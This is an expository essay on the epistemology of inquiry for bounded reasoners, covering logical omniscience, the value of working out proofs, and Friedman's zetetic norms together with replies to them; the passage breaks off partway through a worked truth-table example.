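# Which Logical Questions Should a Limited Reasoner Investigate?

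## What is a logical question, and why must a limited reasoner choose among them?

A logical question is one that reasoning alone could settle, because logic or mathematics fixes its answer. Whether a given formula is a tautology is a logical question, and so is what the billionth digit of π is. Whether it will rain tomorrow is not, because settling that requires observing the weather. People and machines are bounded reasoners, with limited time, memory and computing power, so they will only ever work out a tiny part of logic and mathematics. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have therefore asked which logical questions such a reasoner should take up, and when it should drop them.

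In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, the philosophers Elga and Rayo (2021) describe a case that shows why the usual theory of rational choice is of little help here. Professor Moriarty gives John Watson a logic problem and will set off a bomb at noon unless Watson has solved it. The problem is new to Watson, experienced logicians need hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. Watson then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note takes a tiny bit of effort.

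Watson is clearly permitted to look. But standard Bayesian decision theory, which represents a person's opinions as probabilities, implies that he isn't, because of what it assumes about his opinions before he looks.

### Credence, expected utility and omniscience

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). One common way to interpret the number is through betting. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) sets out a principle by which a person who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow should pay any price below $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains and nothing otherwise.

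Expected utility extends this to all choices. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the option will lead to that outcome. If each dollar counts as one unit, then buying the rain bet for $5 has an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2. Declining it has an expected utility of 0, so the person should buy.

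To apply the rule to Watson, suppose the problem has ten candidate answers and he gives each a credence of 0.1. Suppose also that survival has a utility of 100 for him, death has a utility of 0, and the effort of reaching for the note reduces his utility by 1. Guessing then has an expected utility of 10. Looking at the note has an expected utility of 99 if he is sure that it is correct, so he should look.

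However, the theory rules out those credences. The axioms of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth, and at least as much confidence in each consequence of a claim as in the claim itself. A reasoner who fully met these demands would be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what he believes. An omniscient Watson has credence 1 in the right answer from the start. Answering at once is worth 100 to him and looking at the note first is worth 99, so maximising expected utility requires him to answer without looking.

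As Elga and Rayo point out, the solution to Moriarty's problem gets probability 1 whether the theory assigns probabilities to sentences or to sets of possible situations. This is because the sentence that states the solution is a logical truth, and the solution holds in every possible situation.

The assumption of omniscience was reasonable for the problems on which Bayesian methods first proved themselves. Pettigrew gives the example of someone weighing two hypotheses about how strongly a coin is biased, on the evidence of twenty tosses. The possible results are easy to list, and anyone who understands the set-up can see how they bear on the hypotheses, so it does no harm to treat the person as having seen all this. A well-known betting argument also supports the assumption. If someone's credences break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that are each acceptable by those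 credences but together lose money in every logically possible situation. Watson's problem differs because nobody can survey it in the time he has.

A defender of the theory may reply that omniscience is an ideal and that Watson, through no fault of his own, falls short of it. Without trying to refute this, Elga and Rayo answer that there must still be some sense in which it is reasonable or smart for a man of Watson's abilities to look, and that the standard theory doesn't provide one. That seems to be all the argument needs, because an ideal Watson cannot reach before noon doesn't help him decide what to do about the note.

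### Inaccuracy

Most logical questions are not matters of life and death, and often not even a bet depends on the answer. For these questions, philosophers need a way to measure how good a credence is without referring to practical stakes, and they usually use its distance from the truth. Here, the inaccuracy of a credence is the squared difference between the credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.8 has an inaccuracy of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false. Lower is better, and certainty in a true claim gets the best possible score, 0.

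Pettigrew requires every acceptable measure of inaccuracy to have the property that a person expects her own credence to be less inaccurate than any other, and squaring the difference gives the measure this property. Suppose her credence in a theorem is 0.8. The inaccuracy she should expect is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she announced 0.9 instead, she should expect 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is worse. Since she cannot expect to become more accurate just by changing the number, she has to find something out, and with a logical question she can do that by thinking.

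### Why nobody can work out everything

We could fix this by dropping omniscience and letting Watson be unsure of logical truths, but that alone would permit too much. It would let him be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is irrational if he understands the word "and". One response is to require only that people respect the obvious entailments.

Elga and Rayo show that this compromise fails so long as a single set of credences represents the person's state of mind. Consider a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, and so on up to Aₙ, in which each sentence obviously entails the next. To respect an entailment is to be no more confident of the first sentence than of the second. Writing q for the person's credences, this gives

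q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). He has now respected the entailment from the first sentence to the last, which may be anything but obvious. Many proofs in mathematics are exactly such chains, with easy steps and a surprising end. Someone who respected every obvious entailment at once would have the conclusions of all those proofs built into his credences.

Elga and Rayo respond by representing one state of mind with several sets of credences, each of which applies under different conditions. Whether or not that proposal works, the argument about chains also helps explain why real reasoners miss answers. Watson might find every step easy and still not reach the answer, because he lacks the time to take them all and would have to know which ones to take.

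A reasoner can miss even a very short inference. Elga and Rayo repeat an example from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci about a poker player waiting for a card from a shuffled deck. She has a credence of 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart, and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. It follows that her credence in "an ace or a heart" should be 16/52. In many settings, though, nobody would call her irrational for having a different credence before she has done the sum.

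There are infinitely many such questions. From "it is raining" it follows that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or snowing or Tuesday, and so on. Most consequences of this kind are worthless, and a reasoner who drew them in order would never reach anything interesting, so it must be selective. Skipping the trivial ones would still leave infinitely many questions. The definition of π, for example, fixes infinitely many digits, and the value of each is a separate question.

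Even a single question can take a very long time to answer. The method of truth tables settles whether a formula of propositional logic is a tautology by checking every way of assigning truth and falsity to its letters, with one row for each assignment. Two letters require four rows, and twenty require 1,048,576, which would take twelve days at one row a second. A machine that checked a billion rows a second would finish a table for thirty letters in about a second, but would need more than thirty-six years for sixty. There are often quicker methods, but looking for one also takes time and may fail.

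A limited reasoner has to choose among logical questions because time spent on one proof can't be spent on another. A reasoner who doesn't think about which questions deserve the effort will still work on some and not others, but they will be chosen by habit or accident.

Choosing the wrong logical questions can matter a great deal, even to an expert. Gottlob Frege understood the logical system he had invented, but he did not realise that its axioms entailed a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him in 1902. Elga and Rayo use the episode to distinguish logical competence, which Frege had, from omniscience, which nobody has. Frege had the skill to find the contradiction himself, since the instance of his axiom that Russell singled out is blatantly inconsistent once someone attends to it, but he had not looked at that instance.

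### Credences, revisions and the choice of a proof

Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year student who has just learned the method of truth tables, and whose teacher asks her about Peirce's Law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". The formula is a tautology, though few people see that at a glance. The student is surely not irrational if she is unsure of it when she starts her table, or if she grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

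Pettigrew separates three questions about logical ignorance that are easy to confuse in such a case. The first is how confident the student may be of Peirce's Law now, given what she has and has not worked out. The second is how she should revise her credences in this and related formulas once she has finished the truth table. The third is whether she should draw up the table at all or spend the next ten minutes on something else.

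Knowing which credences to hold and how to revise them does not settle what to prove. Two students in the same examination might start with the same reasonable credences and revise them faultlessly after every proof. One spends the whole hour on a formula worth one mark, while the other skips it and works on a problem worth twenty. The first student has managed her hour badly even though her credences were reasonable throughout, so a rule that covers only credences does not address her error.

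A theory of which logical questions to investigate depends on theories of credence and revision. To judge whether a proof is worth attempting, a student needs a credence about how likely it is to succeed. She also needs some idea of what she would think or do differently afterwards, which depends on how she would revise her beliefs. Any flaw in the theories of credence and revision will therefore carry over into the theory of which questions to investigate. The clearest example is logical omniscience: under a theory of credence in which the student is already certain of every tautology, no proof is ever worth attempting.

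### How the problem arose

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, raised this difficulty for the theory himself. His *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) gives the example of a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize is $10 for naming the digit correctly. A blind guess has one chance in ten of being right and is worth $1 on average, so computing the digit first adds at most $9. Anyone who pays $20 for the computer time has wasted money. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. Watson faces the same problem, with higher stakes and an easier way to find the answer.

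The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year. He held that the problem was entirely general, not specific to π, and proposed loosening the theory so that a person may be unsure of logical truths she has not yet worked out. In 1952, the British statistician I. J. Good had already distinguished rationality that conforms to the axioms however much effort the thinking takes from rationality that takes that effort into account. In 1967 he published a theorem on the value of free information, which Hacking applied to logic, and a year later he applied his ideas about the effort of thinking to programs that search through possible moves in a game. At about the same time, decision analysts, who advise on large choices for a living, asked how much effort an analysis was worth.

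Computer scientists had to take up the problem because programs have to stop reasoning and act. A chess program, for example, must at some point stop searching and move. *Principles of metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) gave a general treatment of the problem under the name still used for it, metareasoning, which means reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

Most epistemologists continued to ask what a person should believe after gathering the evidence. Friedman (2020), in *Zetetic Epistemology*, objected that this starts too late. An inquiry begins when someone first wonders about a question, and it may go on for a long time before there is an answer to believe or doubt. Friedman asked what epistemology would look like if it also included norms of inquiry, which are rules about which questions to open and how to pursue them. Friedman warned that adding these norms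 might change the familiar rules of belief.

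## Can good inquiry conflict with believing what the evidence supports?

Friedman (2020) gives the argument behind that warning in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*. The main example is a woman in the window business who needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, which takes an hour of close attention.

In that hour she could learn a great deal else by watching the crowd or reasoning from what she already knows. She could work out, for example, what time it is in Shanghai or whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life. But if she does much of this, she will lose count. If the building has 3,600 windows, she has one second for each, and spending ten seconds on the time in Shanghai would leave her ten windows short. So she ignores nearly all her other evidence, and she seems right to do so. Friedman argues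 that this conflicts with rules of belief that most epistemologists accept.

### The argument step by step

The rule on the side of inquiry is the Zetetic Instrumental Principle: if someone wants to figure out the answer to a question, she ought to take the necessary means to do so. Friedman uses "zetetic", from a Greek verb for seeking, for whatever concerns inquiry. The principle is a case of the general rule that people ought to take the necessary means to their ends.

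The weaker version of the rule for belief says that a person may form a belief whenever she has excellent evidence for it, and the stronger version says that she ought to. Friedman states matching norms for knowledge, on which a person may, or ought to, come to know whatever she is in a position to know.

Here is the clash with the weaker norm, using the belief that it is past midnight in Shanghai:

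1. The counter wants to know within the hour how many windows the building has, and she will find out only if she keeps her attention on counting.
2. By the Zetetic Instrumental Principle, she ought to keep her attention on counting.
3. She cannot do that and also work out the time in Shanghai.
4. If a person ought to do one thing, she may not do anything incompatible with it.
5. So she may not, during this hour, form the belief that it is past midnight in Shanghai.
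6. But she knows the local time and the time difference, which is excellent evidence that it is past midnight there. By the weaker evidential norm, she may form the belief.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. The counter can still avoid breaking either rule by continuing to count and making no judgment about Shanghai, but Friedman is troubled that the rules together imply that the same judgment is both allowed and not allowed. Under the stronger norm, the counter will break a rule whatever she does, because she ought to form the belief and also ought to do something that prevents her from forming it.

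The deadline in step 1 matters because without it she could work out the time in Shanghai now and count the windows tomorrow, so Friedman confines the argument to urgent inquiries. Step 4 states the usual relation between "ought" and "may". Friedman points out that one could drop this step by rewording the principle to forbid failing to take the necessary means.

The argument also relies on the unlisted assumption that "may" has the same sense in steps 5 and 6. Without it, the two steps do not contradict each other. The law, for example, can permit a guest to do something that etiquette forbids. Friedman holds that the Zetetic Instrumental Principle is an epistemic norm, like the evidential norms, because people get from ignorance to knowledge by following it. Much of the later debate is about whether she is right.

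### Consequences nobody has time to draw

The conflict is especially hard to avoid in logic, where a reasoner can draw new conclusions without making new observations. Friedman imagines seeing a stranger walk a cute dog and then spending the hour concluding that he was not walking a peacock, a polar bear or a glass of orange juice.

A defender of the evidential norms might say that the counter has no evidence about the passers-by until she attends to them, so the norms do not yet apply. This reply fails for the logical consequences of what she already believes, because she already has the premises. Friedman notes that her argument needs only some evidence that the counter could follow up. The counter always has some, because her beliefs always have logical consequences she has not yet drawn.

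How much the stronger norms require depends on what counts as evidence for a logical truth. If a theorem counts as supported because standard probability theory gives it probability 1, then everyone has excellent evidence for every theorem, and anyone who ought to believe what her evidence supports ought to be logically omniscient. The norm for knowledge requires less, since a person is presumably in a position to know only what she could work out with her abilities. That excludes most theorems with hard proofs, but it still leaves infinitely many with easy ones, more than anyone could work through in an hour.

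The question being investigated may itself be a logical one. In another of Friedman's cases, a diner can't work out her share of a restaurant bill, which is an arithmetic problem, while following the conversation at the next table. Similarly, a mathematician halfway through a proof can't continue it while working out true lemmas that have no bearing on it. Some of those lemmas may be nontrivial results that she wants to know and will need next week.

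### When the counter should stop counting

As stated, the Zetetic Instrumental Principle gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose the person counting windows overhears a stranger describe the symptoms of a stroke. She ought to stop counting. But she still wants to know how many windows there are, and she has to keep counting to find out, so the principle implies that she ought to continue.

Friedman replies to cases roughly like this that the principle settles what someone ought to do as an inquirer, and that other considerations can outweigh it. If the window factory rings to report a welding accident, perhaps the person counting should leave, even though as an inquirer she ought to stay.

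The stroke case is harder to treat as an interruption from outside inquiry. The caller from the factory announces an accident, but the stranger has only described some symptoms. The counter has to infer from those symptoms and what she knows about strokes that there is an emergency. So the first thing she should give up the count for is another piece of reasoning.

The principle does not require her to do that reasoning, because it covers only questions she already wants to answer. But suppose what she overhears does make her want to know. She now has two questions and time for one, and under the principle she ought to take the necessary means to answering both. Friedman excludes such cases by stipulating that her inquirers have no competing questions, and grants that the principle would need a qualification to cover them. A bounded reasoner normally has competing questions, so the qualification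 would usually determine which ones she ought to pursue.

Some philosophers prefer a looser instrumental principle, on which a person ought either to take the means or to stop wanting the end. The counter could comply by giving up her wish to count windows, but she could equally well comply by ignoring the stranger, so this principle doesn't settle what she should do either. The evidential norms also don't settle it, because she has excellent evidence about the stroke and excellent evidence that the dog was not a polar bear, and the norms apply equally to both.

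The difference is how much depends on the answer. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats whether to inquire as a choice to which theories of rational choice apply. On that approach, the counter should compare what she would gain by counting with what she would gain by thinking about the stroke. This does not answer the original argument against the evidential norms, which needs only one case in which the counter ought to count. But it does mean that wanting an answer is a poor guide to when she ought to count.

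### Friedman's revision of the rules of belief

Friedman resolves the contradiction by giving up both evidential norms, the one that permits believing what the evidence supports and the one that requires it. She accepts that people may often believe what their evidence supports, but not that they always may. Her reason is that all norms of inquiry are epistemic and all epistemic norms are norms of inquiry, a view she calls the unity of the epistemic and the zetetic. On this view, a person may believe what her evidence supports when doing so serves her inquiries in the right way.

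Friedman argues for unity on the grounds that epistemologists already advise people on how to end up with knowledge. She thinks it would be arbitrary for that advice to cover only the moment when a belief forms. Someone might find out whether a colleague is at work today by going downstairs and knocking on her door. In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman doubts that learning something deliberately like this differs in kind from happening to notice it, so she sees no good reason to evaluate only one of them epistemically. She also asks why anyone should obey epistemic norms that do not help people find things out.

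Friedman admits that the revision has drawbacks. Suppose the diner neglects the bill, eavesdrops, and learns that someone at the next table had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. Two plausible principles are that whatever a person knows, she believes with justification, and that forming a justified belief is always permissible. On Friedman's view, the diner was not permitted to form the belief, so one of the two principles must be false.

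Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, argues that the problem is more serious than this. He describes two people who consult the same reliable website and conclude that a favourite film is showing at eight. Erika is out for an idle walk. Eric is an estate agent with five minutes to check a property before his clients arrive, and because he looks up the film, he doesn't have time to check the bathroom. Eric has clearly done something wrong. But his evidence and method are the same as Erika's, and if the Zetetic Instrumental Principle is epistemic, his belief about the film is epistemically impermissible and hers is not. Which of a person's questions is more urgent depends mostly on practical needs, so the epistemic standing of a belief would depend on them too.

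Domínguez's other main case concerns testimony. Marcus should be at home researching a school assignment, but he is sitting on a bench when he sees a man run into number 12. Police chasing a pickpocket arrive, and Marcus tells them where the man went. If Marcus ought not to have formed the belief that the man went into number 12, it is odd that he does nothing wrong in telling the police, and that they are permitted to believe it on his word.

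Friedman could answer that Marcus does know where the man went, and that the police need nothing more from him. But then a verdict of "impermissible" no longer gives anyone a reason to distrust the belief, and people usually want an epistemic verdict to help them decide whether to trust a belief.

Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, adds two cases in which a belief's usefulness to inquiry doesn't match its rationality. Enzo is a scientist whose colleagues plainly dislike him. He can't work when he worries about this, so through wishful thinking he comes to believe that everyone finds him the friendliest person in the laboratory. His belief is irrational, even though it helps his research go well. Giada looks up while reading under a tree and comes to believe that a bird has just flown by. Her belief is rational, even though it has no bearing on anything she will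 ever investigate. Falbo concludes that the rationality of a belief depends on its fit with the evidence, whatever the believer is trying to find out.

Enzo is the more serious problem for Friedman. She could allow Giada's belief, since it doesn't interfere with anything. To condemn Enzo's, she would have to derive a ban on believing against the evidence from the needs of inquiry, even though breaking that ban helps him inquire. She asks whether to keep a ban on judging without good evidence, but leaves the question open.

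### Separating the belief from the inquiry

Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, denies that there is a contradiction. He distinguishes between evaluating a belief and evaluating the inquiry that produced it. For example, if Holmes is interviewing a murder witness and notices a bird flying strangely outside the window, he ought to attend to the witness. If he watches the bird instead, he inquires irrationally, but his resulting beliefs about the bird may still be rational.

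Thorstad points out that philosophers already accept that a decision can be judged separately from the way someone reached it. If a passer-by tosses a coin to decide whether to save a drowning child, and saves the child because it lands heads, she has formed the intention she ought to have, but she should not have decided by tossing a coin.

In the window case, Thorstad rejects step 6. The evidential norm, as its defenders intended it, concerns which beliefs a person may have at a given moment. It does not give anyone permission to start a process of thought that will lead to those beliefs. Thorstad cites Richard Feldman, a leading defender of the view that belief should fit the evidence, who wrote that this view "doesn't address questions of how to conduct inquiry over periods of time".

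Friedman anticipated this kind of move. She concedes that norms about having beliefs do not directly contradict the Zetetic Instrumental Principle, but she finds it uncomfortable that the counter is permitted to have a belief but not to form it. This is uncomfortable only if permission to be in a state normally brings permission to get into it. Outside epistemology, it often doesn't. For example, someone can be permitted to be in Paris at noon but not to leave work to travel there.

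Falbo objects that norms of inquiry sometimes apply to the belief itself. This objection is weak in the window case, because forming the belief distracts the person counting, but having it would do no harm. It is stronger in Enzo's case, because his belief helps him for as long as he holds it. Thorstad discusses a similar case, in which a laboratory head will work badly if she faces the fact that her staff do not love her. He replies that shutting out the evidence may be a rational strategy for her, although believing that they love her would be irrational. This seems a fair answer to Falbo too, because Enzo has to do something to make himself hold the comforting belief, and a norm of inquiry can apply to what he does.

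Thorstad thinks epistemologists can keep their theories of belief and also study inquiry. Whether the norms of inquiry are epistemic depends on what makes a norm epistemic. In this paper he counts a norm as epistemic if it derives from the value of things like true belief and knowledge. A duty to gather evidence can qualify, but the Zetetic Instrumental Principle qualifies only in part, because it also derives from what the inquirer wants.

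### Practical norms with an epistemic goal

Falbo thinks this is still too generous. A cook who wants to make a gourmet dinner has a reason to go to the shops, and a gardener who wants vegetables has a reason to water her plants. Nobody concludes that there are special gastronomic and horticultural kinds of "ought". Both people are acting on ordinary practical reasons that happen to serve culinary or gardening goals. Likewise, Falbo argues, the goal of knowing how many windows a building has does not make the norms for pursuing it epistemic.

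She supports this with an example from the philosopher Sophie Horowitz. People inquire better when they are not hungry, so if every norm that promotes successful inquiry is epistemic, a hungry inquirer has an epistemic reason to eat a sandwich, which is hard to believe.

The philosopher Christoph Kelp argues that inquiry is special. Someone can go shopping without wanting to cook, but nobody can inquire without trying to find something out. Inquiry therefore has a built-in aim, as chess does, and Kelp holds that each activity of this sort has its own norms. The rules of chess don't require a player to eat a snack, even if it would improve their game. Falbo replies that baseball and card games also have built-in aims, and that recognising a separate kind of normativity for each would be extravagant. She adds that people designed the rules of chess, whereas inquiry is a much more natural practice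 without such fixed rules.

The sandwich example is less persuasive when the action is reasoning. Drawing an inference is itself thinking, not just an aid to thinking as eating is, so one could call the choice between two inferences epistemic without saying the same about the choice to eat. But Falbo's argument from the cook and the gardener does apply to inferences, because it covers anything a person does for the sake of a goal.

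If Falbo is right, the window case is a familiar kind of conflict. She compares it with Robert Nozick's example of a mother who has convincing courtroom evidence of her son's guilt but would be miserable if she believed it. Domínguez also concludes from his cases that the Zetetic Instrumental Principle is practical. Friedman observes that practical norms would then regularly forbid judgments that epistemic norms allow. Her opponents can accept this, because they never claimed that an epistemic permission settles what a person should do.

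Philosophers still disagree about whether any norms of inquiry are epistemic. Thorstad moved closer to Falbo's position in a 2022 paper, *There Are No Epistemic Norms of Inquiry*, which defends the claim in its title. Carolina Flores and Elise Woodard argued in 2023 that some norms on gathering evidence are epistemic.

### Deriving both kinds of norm from reasons

In *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen agrees with Friedman that norms of inquiry and epistemic norms should be unified, but thinks she starts from the wrong principle. Wanting to know how many blades of grass are on the lawn does not oblige anyone to count them, and a person can have good reason to find out when the staff meeting starts even if she would rather not know.

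He therefore replaces wanting with having a reason. If there is reason to answer a question, and an action has some chance of helping to answer it, then there is a reason to take that action. The strength of this reason depends on how strong the reason to have the answer is and how likely the action is to help.

The same principle extends to belief, because answering a question consists in believing the true answer. Suppose you hear a noise behind you and have reason to find out what made it. It may have been a cat, a child or an intruder, but your evidence makes none of these likely. You therefore have only a weak reason to believe any one of them, but a strong reason to turn round. If you turn and see a cat, you then have a strong reason to believe that a cat made the noise. Steglich-Petersen holds that what philosophers call epistemic reasons are just the reasons for belief that arise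 in this way.

The contradiction then becomes a question of which reasons are stronger. The counter has strong reason to know the number of windows. She has little or no reason to know whether more men than women have walked past in the last ten seconds, so her excellent evidence about this gives her little or no reason to form the belief. His principle also handles the stroke case better than Friedman's does. The counter has strong reason to know whether the stranger is having a stroke, even if she has never wondered about it, and she can very likely find out with a moment's thought.

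The usual objection is that such a theory leaves people with too few reasons. Steglich-Petersen notices that his computer's name has fewer than ten letters. This seems to give him reason to believe it has fewer than twelve, fewer than thirteen, and so on. On his theory, it gives him reason to believe these things only if there is some reason to have true beliefs about them.

He replies that evidence counts in favour of a belief because it makes the belief likely to be true. He then asks why that likelihood would count in the belief's favour if there were no reason at all to have a true belief on the matter. He adds that anyone who thinks there is always some reason to have true beliefs can combine this view with his theory and recover the familiar evidential verdicts.

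That defence is reasonable, but it makes the case of Giada and her bird harder for him to explain. He has to say either that there was some slight reason for her to know about the bird or that seeing it gave her no reason to believe it was there. Falbo also worries that epistemologists who adopt this kind of view will tell people they have reason to investigate questions whose answers they do not care about. That may be a defect in a theory of belief, but a theory of which logical questions to pursue has to cover whether people have such reasons.

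### Is it a fault never to attempt an easy proof?

A student who knows the method of truth tables could verify Peirce's Law in a couple of minutes with a four-row table, but she never does. If people ought to know whatever they are in a position to know, she is at fault, but so is everyone, all the time, for not working through countless other proofs. If people are only permitted to know such things, the rules of belief don't oblige her to try.

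For Friedman, whether the student should draw up the table depends on what she is trying to find out. If she wants to know today whether the formula is a tautology, and the table is her only way to find out, she commits an epistemic fault by not drawing it up. If she has no interest in the formula, she commits no fault by not doing so. And if she is in the middle of an urgent inquiry that drawing up the table would ruin, she would commit a fault by drawing it up.

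Thorstad can say that her uncertainty about the formula is rational at every moment and that she still inquires badly. On the account in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, her fault could be epistemic, provided the value of true belief gives her a duty to investigate. He later concluded that there are no epistemic norms of inquiry, in which case her fault is not epistemic.

Falbo's position implies that the student is never epistemically at fault for leaving the proof alone, though she has been imprudent if she fails an examination as a result. Likewise, Frege never looked at the instance of his axiom that Russell singled out, and any fault in his not checking it would be practical. That is a surprising conclusion about a logician and the consistency of his own system.

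Steglich-Petersen's theory gives a more natural verdict on Frege. He had very strong reason to know whether his axioms were consistent, so he had some reason to examine their instances. The strength of that reason depends on how likely it seemed at the time that examining them would reveal anything. Similarly, the student is at fault if she has decisive reason to know whether Peirce's Law is a tautology, even if she has never wanted to know. But someone who never infers that a name with fewer than ten letters has fewer than thirteen has normally done nothing wrong, even though the proof is easy.

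## What does a reasoner gain from working out a logical truth?

On Steglich-Petersen's theory, reasons to inquire can be stronger or weaker. When the inquiry is an observation, Bayesian decision theory can measure that strength. For example, a weather forecast is worth more to someone who might leave her umbrella at home because of it than to someone who will take the umbrella anyway. But the same calculation gives every proof a value of zero, because the theory assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical truth. We need a version of the theory without that assumption to work out what a proof is worth.

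### Worlds a reasoner has not ruled out

Hacking takes up Savage's problem about the remote digit of π in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, reprinted from 1967). The standard theory divides a person's credence among logically possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. Hacking divides it among her personally possible worlds, which are those she has not yet ruled out by observing or reasoning, even if logic rules them out. Someone who has not computed the billionth digit of π has at least ten such worlds, one for each value from 0 to 9, although nine of those values are logically impossible.

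A proof then removes possibilities just as an observation does. In an example from Pettigrew, seeing a goat rules out every world without a goat there. Deriving Peirce's Law rules out every world in which it is false. In both cases, the reasoner reduces her credence in the excluded worlds to 0 and multiplies her other credences by a single factor so that they add up to 1 again. Philosophers call this conditionalizing.

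The betting argument for omniscience still needs an answer, since someone who is unsure of a logical truth will accept bets that lose money in every logically possible world. Pettigrew compares her to someone who has never heard that Cary Grant and Archibald Leach were the same man. He will accept a bet that loses in every world that could really have existed, since one man could not have been two different people, but nobody thinks this makes him irrational. On Hacking's view, a person's bets show that she is irrational only if together they lose in every world she has not ruled out.

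### The value of free information

I. J. Good's theorem concerns someone who will choose an act later and can first learn something for free. What she will learn is which of several groups of worlds, E₁, …, Eₖ, contains the actual world. The groups do not overlap, and together they include every world still open to her. Write c(w) for her present credence in world w, and u(a, w) for the utility of act a in that world. Let a₀ be the act she would choose now and aᵢ the act she would choose after learning Eᵢ. The theorem states that

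Σᵢ Σ_{w in Eᵢ} c(w) u(aᵢ, w) ≥ Σ_w c(w) u(a₀, w).

The left side is the utility she now expects if she learns before choosing, and the right side is what she expects if she chooses at once. So she never expects to do worse by learning first. She expects to do strictly better if she has some credence that what she learns will make another option better than a₀.

Learning something true can leave a reasoner worse off. Pettigrew imagines someone who gives equal credence to sun, wind and rain. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her in any weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so she would stay in. If she learns that it is not raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10 and she goes. But if it is in fact windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got if she had learned nothing.

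Even so, she should want to know whether it is raining. She has a 2/3 chance of learning that it is dry, in which case she expects 10, and a 1/3 chance of learning that it is raining, in which case she stays in and gets 8. She would average 9⅓, compared with 8 if she decided now.

The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. For each act a and group Eᵢ, let g(i, a) be the sum of c(w) u(a, w) over the worlds in Eᵢ. This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from those worlds. If she decides now, she must choose one act for all the groups, and the best she can expect is

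max_a Σᵢ g(i, a).

If she learns first, she can choose the best act for each group separately and expects

Σᵢ max_a g(i, a).

The second amount can't be smaller, because she could always choose a₀ in every group. Conditionalizing doesn't change this, because it multiplies her credences in all the worlds of a group by the same factor, so the same act remains best for that group.

The theorem assumes that what she learns is true, that learning it changes nothing else that matters, and that she will revise her credences and choose as the theory prescribes. It can fail without these conditions.

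The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson proved the theorem before Good did, in a 1931 paper that asked why people prefer probabilities based on more data. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, on two manuscript pages that he never published. Hosiasson's result is also more general than Good's. She showed that if one source of information is at least as informative as another, a person never expects to do worse by consulting the first. So when reasoning takes no time or effort, a student never expects to do worse by completing three rows of a truth table instead of two.

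### The gain in accuracy

Often no decision depends on a logical question. In 1997, the philosopher Graham Oddie proved a version of the theorem that needs no decision, because it measures the gain in accuracy. Write I(c, w) for the inaccuracy of credences c in world w, and cᵢ for the credences she will have after learning Eᵢ. Then

Σᵢ Σ_{w in Eᵢ} c(w) I(cᵢ, w) ≤ Σ_w c(w) I(c, w).

A reasoner never expects free information to make her less accurate, and she expects it to make her more accurate if it might change her credences.

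The proof relies on a person expecting her own credences to be more accurate than any others. Once she has learned Eᵢ, she will expect her new credences cᵢ to be at least as accurate as her old ones. This holds whichever group she learns, and her current expectation is an average over the groups, so she already expects her new credences to be at least as accurate as her current ones.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a stronger result in 2006. They compared all the plans a person could adopt for revising her credences in response to what she learns, and showed that she expects to be most accurate if she conditionalizes. One of these plans is to ignore the information and keep her present credences. She therefore expects to be at least as accurate if she conditionalizes as if she ignores the information, and Oddie's result follows.

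When inaccuracy is measured by squared differences, the expected gain equals the expected squared change in the person's credence. Suppose a student has a credence of 0.8 in a theorem, which gives her an expected inaccuracy of 0.16. If an hour's work will take her to 0.9 or 0.7, with equal chances, she expects to gain 0.1² = 0.01. If the work will settle whether the theorem is true, she expects to gain the full 0.16.

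### A truth table, row by row

Pettigrew applies this to Jonas, a beginner in logic whose teacher asks him whether p → (q → p) is a tautology. The truth table has four rows, and each can be marked true or false, so there are sixteen ways to fill in the final column. Only the column with "true" in every row is logically possible, but Jonas has not ruled out any of the sixteen, and Pettigrew supposes that he gives each a credence of 1/16.

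His credence that the formula is a tautology is therefore 1/16. When he finds that the first row is true, he rules out the eight columns that begin with "false", and his credence doubles to 1/8. It doubles with each further true row, to 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1.

A person with credence x in a claim expects an inaccuracy of x(1 − x), so Jonas begins with an expected inaccuracy of 1/16 × 15/16 = 15/256. If he works out one row, there is a 1/2 chance that it will come out false, in which case he will know that the formula is not a tautology and his inaccuracy will be 0. If it comes out true, which is equally likely, he will have a credence of 1/8 and an expected inaccuracy of 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64. His expected inaccuracy after one row is the average of the two, 7/128. The same method gives the other entries in the middle column below.

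| Rows completed | Expected inaccuracy, judged before he starts | Credence if every row so far is true | Expected inaccuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15/256 (0.059) | 1/16 | 15/256 (0.059) |
| 1 | 7/128 (0.055) | 1/8 | 7/64 (0.109) |
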